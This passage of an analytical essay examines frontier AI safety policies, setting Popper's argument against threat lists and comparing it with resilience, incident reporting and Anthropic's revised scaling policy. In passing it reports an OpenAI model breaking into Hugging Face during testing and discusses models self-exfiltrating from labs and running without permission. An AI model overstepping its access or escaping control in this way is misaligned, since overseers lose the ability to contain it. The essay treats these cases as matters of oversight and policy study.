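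This rule counts against a law that would make today's thresholds hard to change or punish people for criticizing them. It also counts against any event that would leave nobody able to correct errors, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Critical rationalists therefore have their own reason to prevent some disasters, even if they distrust forecasts of when they might come.

### Trends, laws and longtermism

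Masrani turned Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be among people's highest moral priorities. Longtermists often compare actions by expected value, which means multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. Masrani's example is a revised draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper that estimates the number of future people by multiplying centuries by lives per century:

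- if people stay on Earth, 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ lives;
- if digital minds spread through the galaxy, 10¹¹ × 10³⁴ = 10⁴⁵ lives.

Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation if the future could hold 10¹⁴ lives, and 10³⁶ if it could hold 10⁴⁵. Masrani objects that such calculations apply assumed rates to periods about which nobody knows anything.

Masrani calls the mistake of treating a trend as though it must continue "false linearity", a term he takes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Laws of nature hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. A trend, such as the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may stop or reverse at any time. Masrani argues that forecasts of superintelligence rest only on trends. He gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a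 nonsensical prediction (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals human intelligence).

His argument shows at most that no law guaranteed that forecast. A forecast can be reasonable without a guarantee, and AI has advanced so far since he wrote that the example now weakens his case. Frontier safety policies also don't depend on calculations like those above, because the harms they list would be severe for people alive today. His warning about trends does apply when a developer schedules its safety work by extrapolating test scores.

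Velthoven and Marcus (2024) extend the argument to regulation in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*, citing Deutsch's remark that regulating AGI before anyone knows how it will work is like regulating starships. They also argue that current AI cannot create new explanations and that progress along current lines is leading away from AGI.

That part of their case quickly became outdated, as Astra's discovery of unreported software flaws showed. Popper's argument doesn't depend on it. If AI systems can make discoveries, knowledge will grow faster, and more events will depend on things nobody knows today. Popper also meant his proof to cover machines, so even a very capable model could not predict its own discoveries.

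### From unpredictability to a budget

Popper and Masrani were not writing about frontier safety policies. To get from their argument to advice about spending, a critic has to reason roughly like this:

1. The worst harms from advanced AI will depend on discoveries that nobody has made.
2. Nobody can predict the content of those discoveries.
3. A list of future harms is therefore prophecy, and safeguards designed around it will probably protect against the wrong things.
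4. Faster error correction helps against any harm, whether or not anyone predicted it.
5. Developers and governments should therefore move money from threat lists to error correction.

Popper's argument directly supports only the claim that the content of future discoveries cannot be predicted. The claim that the worst harms will depend on new discoveries is itself a forecast that unknown routes to disaster will matter more than known ones. A critic who thinks the future growth of knowledge is unknowable is no better placed than anyone else to know this. The critic can offer it as a conjecture, since earlier generations often met dangers they had not imagined, but it needs evidence like any other conjecture.

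The word "prophecy" also misdescribes the purpose of most lists. A developer that lists attacks on water plants is saying that such an attack could happen and would do great harm. It doesn't have to believe the attack will happen, just as a city can buy fire engines without predicting a fire.

Developers can also learn some of what they need without forecasting it. Popper's proof concerns a predictor's own future results, but a safety team often wants to know what other people will soon be able to do. If a company has trained a model but not yet released it, the team can test it now to learn what the public could do with it after its release. This advantage disappears if a rival releases a similar model first, or if users later find abilities that the testers missed.

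### Does the argument prove too much?

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that Popper's argument would rule out ordinary planning. In Masrani's summary of their exchange, Daniel pointed out that social, economic and technological change are the clearest examples of what Popper called unpredictable, yet nobody concludes that governments should do nothing about the future. Daniel saw only a difference of degree between preparing for climate change and preparing for dangerous AI. In both cases people can say what would happen if a trend continued, such as what a computer as powerful as a brain would cost in a given year if chips kept improving at their past rate.

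Daniel also argued that planners could not avoid the problem by keeping to well-defined questions. An accurate forecast of warming in 2100 is of little use if a misaligned AI system kills everyone in 2050. He added that planners who relied on apparently well-defined trends produced famous failures such as *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*.

Masrani replied that the two problems differ in kind. Climate scientists can use physical laws, including the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapor. Nobody knows of comparable laws governing the arrival of superintelligence. He also argued that the failed forecasts Daniel cited supported his own position, because the forecasters had treated trends as laws. He said he was objecting to long-range forecasts about humanity as a whole, not to all prediction, and he accepted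 that people may extrapolate a trend if they do not carry it arbitrarily far.

Masrani is right about the physics, but it covers only part of a climate forecast. It helps scientists estimate how much warming a given quantity of gas will cause. How much gas people will emit depends on inventions, prices and elections, for which there are no such laws. Climate policy manages with conditional predictions, such as "if emissions follow this path, temperatures will rise by about this much". Popper allowed such predictions, and Daniel said they would be enough for longtermists too. Masrani's reply therefore works best against anyone who gives a date for superintelligence. It is much weaker against a policy that takes effect only if a model passes a test, especially since such policies mostly concern the next few models rather than the next few centuries.

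In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon argues that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, then nobody has it now. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Someone today might correctly predict what later scientists will believe, and Popper's definition would only stop us from calling it future knowledge. Gordon adds that people who can't know the whole future may still know parts of it.

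The discovery of Neptune illustrates his point. In the nineteenth century, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist, and where it would be. Johann Galle then looked and found it. A defender of Popper can say that Adams and Le Verrier had already made the discovery on paper. If so, a threat analyst who works out a new kind of attack on paper has also made a discovery, and can add it to a list before any criminal tries it. This defence preserves Popper's premise but makes it much less relevant to policy.

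Popper's longer proof doesn't rest on the definition in the same way, but it doesn't show how much of the future will depend on new knowledge either. Gordon would bet that unforeseen discoveries will influence history, and denies only that Popper has proved it by logic. Taken as a well-supported guess, the premise is still a good reason to doubt that any threat list is complete, though it gives little reason to think the existing entries are mistaken.

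### Is an if-then commitment a prediction?

Strictly speaking, "if a model can do X, we will require Y" is a promise, so it can be kept or broken but not true or false. The predictions lie behind it. For the water plants there are at least two:

- if people without expert knowledge get a model that can reach the dosing controls, more attacks will succeed;
- if the developer gives access only to vetted security staff, fewer attacks will succeed than if it releases the model to everyone.

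Both predictions have the conditional form that Popper approved of, and neither includes a date. The prediction about restricted access also fits the Mises Institute's formula for the kind of prediction Popper liked, "if you want A, do B". People can test it by doing B and seeing whether A follows.

A good threat model also meets Deutsch's demand for an explanation that is hard to alter. In the water plant example, the gang fails without AI because none of its members understands the dosing machinery. If they could learn this from a manual or hire a retired engineer, the explanation would be wrong, and a critic could check whether that is so. By contrast, nobody could refute the claim that a sufficiently capable model will find some way to cause a disaster. OpenAI's clause about new routes to harm "with no ready precedent" has the same weakness, although it may still be useful as a reminder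 that the list has gaps.

A developer still has to forecast when it decides which commitments to prepare for. It can write hundreds of if-then rules, but its safety team can build serious tests and safeguards for only a few. The team has to judge which capabilities are likely to arrive soon and when to start on safeguards that take a long time to build. Deutsch advises acting on the best explanation available. That helps the team choose between rival accounts of a single threat, but it doesn't help much when two threats both have good explanations and the team can prepare for only one.

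### What a detector has to assume

Critics who would rather fund detection face an objection from Popper's own philosophy. Popper denied that people build theories from neutral observations. He once began a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he notes that most anatomists who dissected hearts before William Harvey observed the wrong things, because they looked for what they expected to see.

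An alarm also depends on a guess about what might fail. A water plant has a chlorine sensor because somebody guessed that the dosing might go wrong, and that sensor would not detect an intruder changing the water pressure. A budget for noticing "errors of any kind" gives engineers no more guidance than Popper's instruction gave the students. They must first guess what might fail, and those guesses will look much like a list of threats.

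A critical rationalist can reply that guesses can be less specific for detection than for prevention. Plant operators know what normal operation looks like, so they can investigate any departure from it without a theory of who caused it. Doctors can notice an unusual number of sick people before they know whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a new disease. Popper wanted people to make many guesses and discard the bad ones, which is easier with a monitoring rule than with a safeguard that took two years to build.

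This reply largely succeeds, but general alarms have drawbacks. Somebody must still choose what to measure, and a system that flags every departure from normal will produce many false alarms. Some of the harm will also have happened by the time doctors notice unusual numbers of patients.

Even a good alarm shows only that something doesn't fit. Somebody still has to think of an explanation and check it to find out which assumption is wrong. Deutsch gave Walker the example of physicists who seemed to have measured neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, moving faster than light. The cause was a faulty connector in their equipment. At the water plant, the sensor's reading was correct, but the engineer suspected faulty equipment. Staff who had already considered that an intruder might change the dose would probably have recognized the attack sooner. Naming a threat can therefore shorten detection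 latency, which gives supporters of faster correction a reason to fund some threat modeling.

### Will the fix arrive in time?

If future discoveries cannot be predicted, nobody can foresee when someone will discover how to stop a new harm, any more than they can foresee the harm itself. A government that relies on error correction is therefore relying on someone to discover a solution in time. Deutsch recognizes this problem with asteroids. He thinks people might regret having no fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships if an asteroid appeared with a year's warning and the ships took longer than that to build.

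Defenders of error correction can fairly reply that many corrections require no discovery. An operator can cut a plant's network connection, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, without understanding exactly what went wrong. The unpredictability of science matters much more for a new pathogen, because containing the harm may depend on a vaccine or treatment that nobody has yet designed.

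Deutsch argues more broadly that the people who might destroy civilization are few, while many people could work on countermeasures. He believes defenders have a natural advantage unless they restrict themselves. This general explanation is plausible, but it concerns the balance between attacks and defenses that nobody has invented yet, so it can't settle who will be ahead in a particular field in a particular year. If Deutsch can rely on a general explanation of how knowledge protects people, a supporter of threat lists can rely on a general explanation of how a model would help an attacker.

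Supporters of naming specific threats can't predict discoveries either, as OpenAI's late work on safeguards for the Critical level showed. But naming a danger makes it possible to start looking for safeguards early, which is more valuable when the search may take an unpredictable length of time.

### A threshold as a bold conjecture

Critical rationalists can regard thresholds as compatible with their method. Popper held that a good scientific theory prohibits certain events, and that the more it prohibits, the better it is. He thought evidence supports a theory only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could easily have failed, and that scientists must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Astrologers, he argued, avoid refutation by making their prophecies so vague that they can hardly fail.

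The water plant threshold can meet these conditions. The developer is guessing that a model that reaches the dosing controls in no more than one in twenty tries will not enable a gang without expert knowledge to poison a town. A single poisoning carried out by such a gang with such a model would count heavily against the guess, and the developer would have to lower the threshold. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk rules out much less. Velthoven and Marcus have doubts about regulating AGI, but they want governments to state the philosophy behind their AI policies openly so that others can criticize it and learn from its mistakes. Publishing a precise threshold and the reasons for it would serve the same purpose.

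Real tests are seldom as decisive as this suggests. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that astronomers would not have abandoned Newton's theory if Galle had failed to find Neptune, because they could have blamed the Earth's atmosphere or an asteroid belt for hiding the planet. A developer could similarly explain away an attack by saying that the gang had unusual help or that the plant's defenses were unusually weak. The developer can limit such excuses by stating in advance what kind of attacker and plant the threshold assumes.

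Popper also worried about people who rescue a failed theory by reinterpreting it. Developers often revise their policies, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a revision reflects learning or evasion. It helps to check whether the new version prohibits more or less than the old one. A company that replaces "once in twenty tries" with "once in fifty" has made a stricter claim. If it replaces the number with "a significant risk" just as a model approaches the limit, it has made the claim harder to refute.

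A successful safeguard can also make it hard to tell whether the threat was real. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. When a developer predicts an attack and adds a safeguard, the attack may never come, either because the safeguard worked or because the threat was never serious. Years without an attack are therefore not strong evidence for either explanation. The developer learns more by attacking replica plants with and without the safeguard, and can find out that the threshold was too high before a real attack does harm.

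### What the argument rules out and what it leaves open

The table applies Popper's argument to five claims that someone might make in defense of a policy or a budget.

| Claim | Effect of Popper's argument |
|---|---|
| Our list covers every severe risk | Rules it out, because a new discovery could open another route to harm |
| A weapon based on an undiscovered principle will appear by 2030 | Rules it out as a scientific prediction |
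| Test scores will keep rising at this year's rate | Leaves it open as a guess about a trend, but no law guarantees it |
| If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, more people will be able to make it | Leaves it open, because the claim is conditional and concerns a known danger |
| If we stop listing threats, staff will still notice and contain new ones in time | Gives it no support, because success may depend on explanations and fixes that nobody has yet |

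A policy that accounted for this argument would describe its list of threats as incomplete, give each entry a threat model that critics could challenge, and explain how people can add or remove entries. It would not promise that today's safeguards will suit much more capable models.

Popper's logic cannot determine how to divide a budget. A developer choosing between another test and a better alarm needs historical evidence of how often people have foreseen harms of the relevant kind and how quickly they have contained the ones they missed.

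## The case for funding detection and rapid response

Someone can favor faster error correction without sharing Popper's view of knowledge or Deutsch's confidence in future discoveries. The practical case for putting money there is that analysts often guess wrong about which disaster to prevent, while a team that can trace an intruder or shut down a faulty system is useful in many kinds of emergency. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In *The Rise of Resilience* (2010), Boin, Comfort and Demchak credit him as one of the first to establish the idea of resilience in the social sciences, but add that his book inspired little empirical research.

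### Wildavsky's rule for choosing

Wildavsky (1979) drew the contrast between anticipation and resilience days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. He argued that possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so guarding against all of them would use up the money and skill needed when something unexpected happens. He wanted to guard only against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they appeared. For energy, this meant keeping several sources of power so that trouble with one would not leave the country helpless. He also conceded that leaving everything to resilience would "overload capability for response".

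Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight but large reserves of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, organization and communication. An experienced engineer at a water plant is one such resource, because they can help respond to an intruder, a flood or a burst main.

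Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* turned this difference into a rule. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If only one of these conditions holds, he would shift the balance toward resilience, because a badly aimed precaution may do more harm than good. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks met only the first condition, since the company had described the capability in advance but had not worked out the safeguards. Under Wildavsky's rule, more of the effort would have gone to detection and response.

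Wildavsky's rule depends on how much people know, but not on whether they could recover from a mistake. Short raises this problem for environmental damage, which may become irreversible. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Without that exception, following his rule would mean using trial and error against a new contagious pathogen just because nobody could predict it or knew how to stop it.

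Short also points out that backups protect a system only if they fail independently. Wildavsky wanted many small trials, so that everyone else could learn from one failure. But if a thousand companies rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it could harm all of them at once, before any of them could learn from another's failure.

### Collingridge and the cost of changing course

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave similar advice in response to a problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (Collingridge 1980, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This dilemma arises because people learn about a technology by using it, and come to depend on it as they do. Genus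 and Stirling trace part of Collingridge's approach to Popper, but the dilemma doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge.

Threat models are meant to provide knowledge of a technology's harms earlier. Collingridge also looked for ways to keep technology easy to control for longer. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". He favored choices where people would discover and correct a mistake quickly, and where the mistake would leave them little worse off than the right choice. When people can't estimate the control cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less by abandoning them. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which both had long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and specialized infrastructure.

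Developers and their customers can both follow Collingridge's advice without forecasting what will go wrong. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after publishing the weights, which are the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. A water company can stop using an AI system tomorrow only if it has kept its manual controls and trained operators.

Wildavsky thought markets were the best system for learning from mistakes, but Collingridge worried that competitors would all refine the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that improves safety. The race among AI developers to release stronger models lends some support to Collingridge's worry.

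### What the AI proposals would fund

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the center of AI policy. They reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because analysts have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate one. They would rather have governments prepare for shocks such as the theft of a powerful model. Their measures fall into four groups:

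- protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labor markets;
- building capacity through research on AI risks, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government;
- early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
- spreading AI more widely through competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

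Narayanan and Kapoor expect all their proposals except spreading AI more widely to help however AI develops. They acknowledge that spreading AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Open models also conflict with Collingridge's advice, because nobody can take them back once they are released.

The two authors worry little about AI systems acting against human intentions, partly because organizations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens that argument, since OpenAI's model did it during testing, before anyone had trusted it with important work. The case for early warning and incident reports still holds because it doesn't depend on AI being easy to control.

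*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as more developers gain an AI capability, restricting it becomes harder and blocks more of its good uses. The paper therefore proposes reducing the harm a capability does once it is widely available, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying their effects. To limit the harm from attacks on the water plants, a government might prosecute people who sell attack tools, pay for stronger network security and store clean water for emergencies.

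Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that such proposals leave open how to put them into practice. A developer's policy covers its own decisions, but an emergency may also involve cloud companies, grid operators and government agencies that have never seen one another's plans. According to Mengesha, current policies have no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but then fails to make itself more powerful. This coordination gap would leave people to discuss who should do what for the first time in the middle of a crisis.

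Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, and each organization would file plans stating what would trigger a response, what it would do and what resources it would use. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and drills would test them. Organizations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, while those that ignored their own triggers could forfeit a bond. The plans are if-then commitments for response, and the library is another list of imagined threats. Mengesha recognizes that the library could be too narrow and that organizations might file plans they can't carry out.

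China already has a general emergency system that could include AI. Its law divides emergency management into four stages, in which officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for early signs, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In 2025 a national standards committee applied these stages to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose work for each stage in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They would fund capability tests and safeguards before an emergency, continuous monitoring for early signs, the means to suspend dangerous models during an emergency, and blame-free investigations and exercises afterwards. Thresholds would be one part of this planning. They compare their priorities to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes,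 so their proposal only partly supports moving money toward response.

### Matching purchases to delays

The table compares these proposals by showing which part of correction time each purchase would shorten. It uses the earlier example of the attack on the water plant, which began at 2:00 and ended when staff regained control at 10:30.

| Part of correction time | What money would buy | Possible effect at the plant |
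|---|---|---|
| Onset to alert | Continuous monitoring of models and networks | An alarm sounds at 2:15 instead of 5:00 |
| Alert to recognition | Shared incident reports and analysts on call | The engineer has read about a similar attack and suspects an intruder at once |
| Recognition to decision | Written authority to stop a system, and drills in using it | The operator switches to manual control without waiting for the manager |
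| Decision to containment | A standing response team, tested shutdown tools and staff to install patches | The team cuts the connection within minutes, then closes the same flaw at other plants |

Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI has used monitoring to detect and end automated scams, influence operations and malware campaigns. They also propose that companies that rent out computing power watch for models running without permission. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live indicators become occasional checks, and that repeated false alarms create pressure to relax the standards.

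The authority to stop a system is easy to write into a policy, but managers may resist it because it limits their discretion. One example is OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work unless they can rule out a grave alert. A stop can also be limited to part of a system. In February 2024, Google paused only its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after discovering a problem with the results.

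Developers have to prepare response teams before an emergency because, as Boin and colleagues stress, mobilizing quickly depends on earlier investment in resources, training and cooperation between organizations. Mengesha thinks a basic registry would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. As with alarms, though, organizers have to guess which emergencies to rehearse.

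### When the law starts the clock

Incident reporting is the part of this program that legislators have gone furthest in requiring. The deadlines vary with the type of incident.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
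| SB 53, California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
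| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |

The New York trigger comes from the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to report.

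All of these reporting deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, not from when the harm begins. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore discover an attack after three weeks, report it the next day and meet the deadline. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but it doesn't require anyone to look for incidents. Legislators who want incidents detected sooner would also have to require monitoring.

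The deadlines are also long compared with some emergencies. If the developer had recognized the attack on the water plant at 9:00, when the plant's engineer did, California's 24-hour deadline would have expired 22 and a half hours after staff regained control. A report can still protect other plants if the authority that receives it warns them. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

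### Who pays for shared protection

Detection and response can help in many emergencies, but Mengesha argues that companies underfund them because the benefits are spread across many people, while the burden falls on the few who must slow their work, limit a product or keep staff on standby. Economists expect markets to supply too little of such public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they have paid.

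In the earlier water plant example, faster correction cut the expected loss by $150 million a year. Suppose this takes a shared response team that costs $10 million a year, so the savings are 15 times the cost. If 1,000 water companies share the risk equally, each gains only $150,000 a year. No single company would pay for the team, and each would prefer that the others did. The AI developer, which may not bear any of the damage, has even less reason to contribute.

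Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. AI companies and governments also disagree about where the danger begins. Mengesha hopes they will invest more if they can see how others plan to respond.

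This is a good explanation for underinvestment in safety, but it doesn't show that response suffers more than prevention, because a developer that delays a dangerous model also bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Zhang and colleagues note that when Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and cited collective action problems as the reason. Mengesha also claims that most existing work concentrates on prevention, but bases this on a survey of proposals rather than a comparison of budgets. In that survey, testing, usage rules and audits are well developed, while Mengesha classes much of the response work, such as crisis management, as ad hoc or underdeveloped.

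The remedy also depends on who benefits. A developer has its own reasons to pay for a switch that stops its models, since it could lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. It has little reason to pay for emergency water supplies or a national response team. The public good argument for taxes, compulsory fees or legal duties is strongest for those items.

### Extinction and the first victims

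Mengesha concedes that preventive investment "continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Nobody can respond after an extinction, and a small reduction in its probability may be worth more than a large reduction in ordinary damage. Mengesha also recognizes that severe harms and short response times can make learning from experience undesirable or impossible. The World Internet Conference draws a similar distinction, recommending prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and thresholds set in advance for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse.

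Defenders of response can accept that prevention is worth more in total and still argue that the next million dollars would do more good if spent on response. A town with an excellent fire code but no fire engine, for example, would probably benefit most from buying the engine. This argument applies to existential risk only if the disaster has an early stage that people can interrupt. A response team could stop a model that has begun copying itself between data centers, but it could do little about a sudden, irreversible attack.

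The moral objection applies to smaller harms too. If people learn from accidents, somebody has to suffer them. Wildavsky accepted this openly in his "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks. He judged policies by their total benefits and harms and gave little attention to who received them. Short argues in response that vague promises of future benefit will hardly reassure people whose lives "may be affected adversely by the errors of others".

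Wildavsky's partial answer was that caution also has victims. Forgoing a useful technology can leave poor people without resources they need, so the question is who will bear which risks. He also noted that pioneers suffer the harm from early mistakes. But with AI, the victims may not be the pioneers. The developer collects the revenue from its model, while the people who drink the poisoned water may never have used the model or agreed to the experiment.

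Drills, attacks on replica plants and reports of near misses reduce this unfairness, because they let people learn before anyone is hurt. Mengesha says organizations should learn without real shocks where they can. Compensation could help those who are hurt anyway, though Short observes that American injury law has often failed to compensate people whose injuries took years to appear. Compensation also can't help people who have died, so a program that relies on learning from accidents needs a limit on how bad the first one can be.

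## Policies that rely less on named threats

A developer can set limits in advance while relying less on a detailed list of harms. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026, when it kept its threat list but replaced fixed safeguards for future models with regular public reports on risk. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and proposed limiting models' general ability without naming any harm.

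### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. It has four capability thresholds, which cover AI systems that can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of these kinds;
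- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems;
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, with AI research as the field Anthropic tests for now.

OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's table does not.

Next to each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt protections that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing a model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. It also plans to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such attacks early, so part of its plan depends on error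 correction even for a named threat.

Earlier versions attached a specific list of controls to each future level of ability. Anthropic came to consider these lists "overly rigid", and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, using whatever evidence and safeguards they choose. In the water plant example, the developer would have to argue convincingly that its model won't help a gang poison a town, instead of promising to restrict access after a second success in twenty tries. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and would prefer regulators or other independent bodies to judge.

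Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the threat models, the evidence about what the AI models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must say where its practice departed from the previous report, and whether its decisions to use powerful models internally still look reasonable. These reviews apply error correction to the policy itself, but they still depend on named threats. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) analyzes misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as a threat model, and argues that the company's threat modeling is sufficient.

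Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis if it finds between reports that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed in public. As with the legal deadlines for reporting incidents, the 30 days start only when the company reaches that conclusion.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as binding, but it grades its progress openly and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. In February it set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met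 this goal in October, almost three months early. Goals like this help with the lead-time problem because the work can begin before a model crosses a threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap also includes a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

Anthropic hopes to make outside review of its Risk Reports routine, but the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. Reviewers see an almost unredacted report, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their disagreements. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling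 Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

### Why the thresholds were hard to apply

Anthropic had found that a capability could be hard to recognize even when it was named. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

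The new wording also caused problems. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean that models improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed at which models improve. In July, it decided that AI tools that greatly speed up research would not cross the threshold if other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same.

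Popper's argument doesn't explain these difficulties. Anthropic had listed automated AI research as a threshold since October 2024, so it had anticipated the capability but struggled to define what would count as having it. It had a similar problem with its first policy, which called for a sixfold buffer in scale between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic dropped that figure in 2024 because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer should be.

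### Flexibility and broken promises

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly as a response to competition. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A defender could add that a promise the company would abandon under pressure gives the public false assurance, so a smaller promise that it will keep may be better.

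The drawback is that Anthropic gave up promises that outsiders could have held it to, including its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Critics can also point to three earlier changes in the policy's changelog. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. That May it added to the kinds of insider its security didn't have to stop. Anthropic gave plausible reasons, for example that the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of testing well. Other revisions added thresholds and reports. But each of these three changes reduced what the company had to comply with. Popper thought a good conjecture rules a lot out, so on his view that is a reason for suspicion.

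Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its protections match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, when a pause might matter most.

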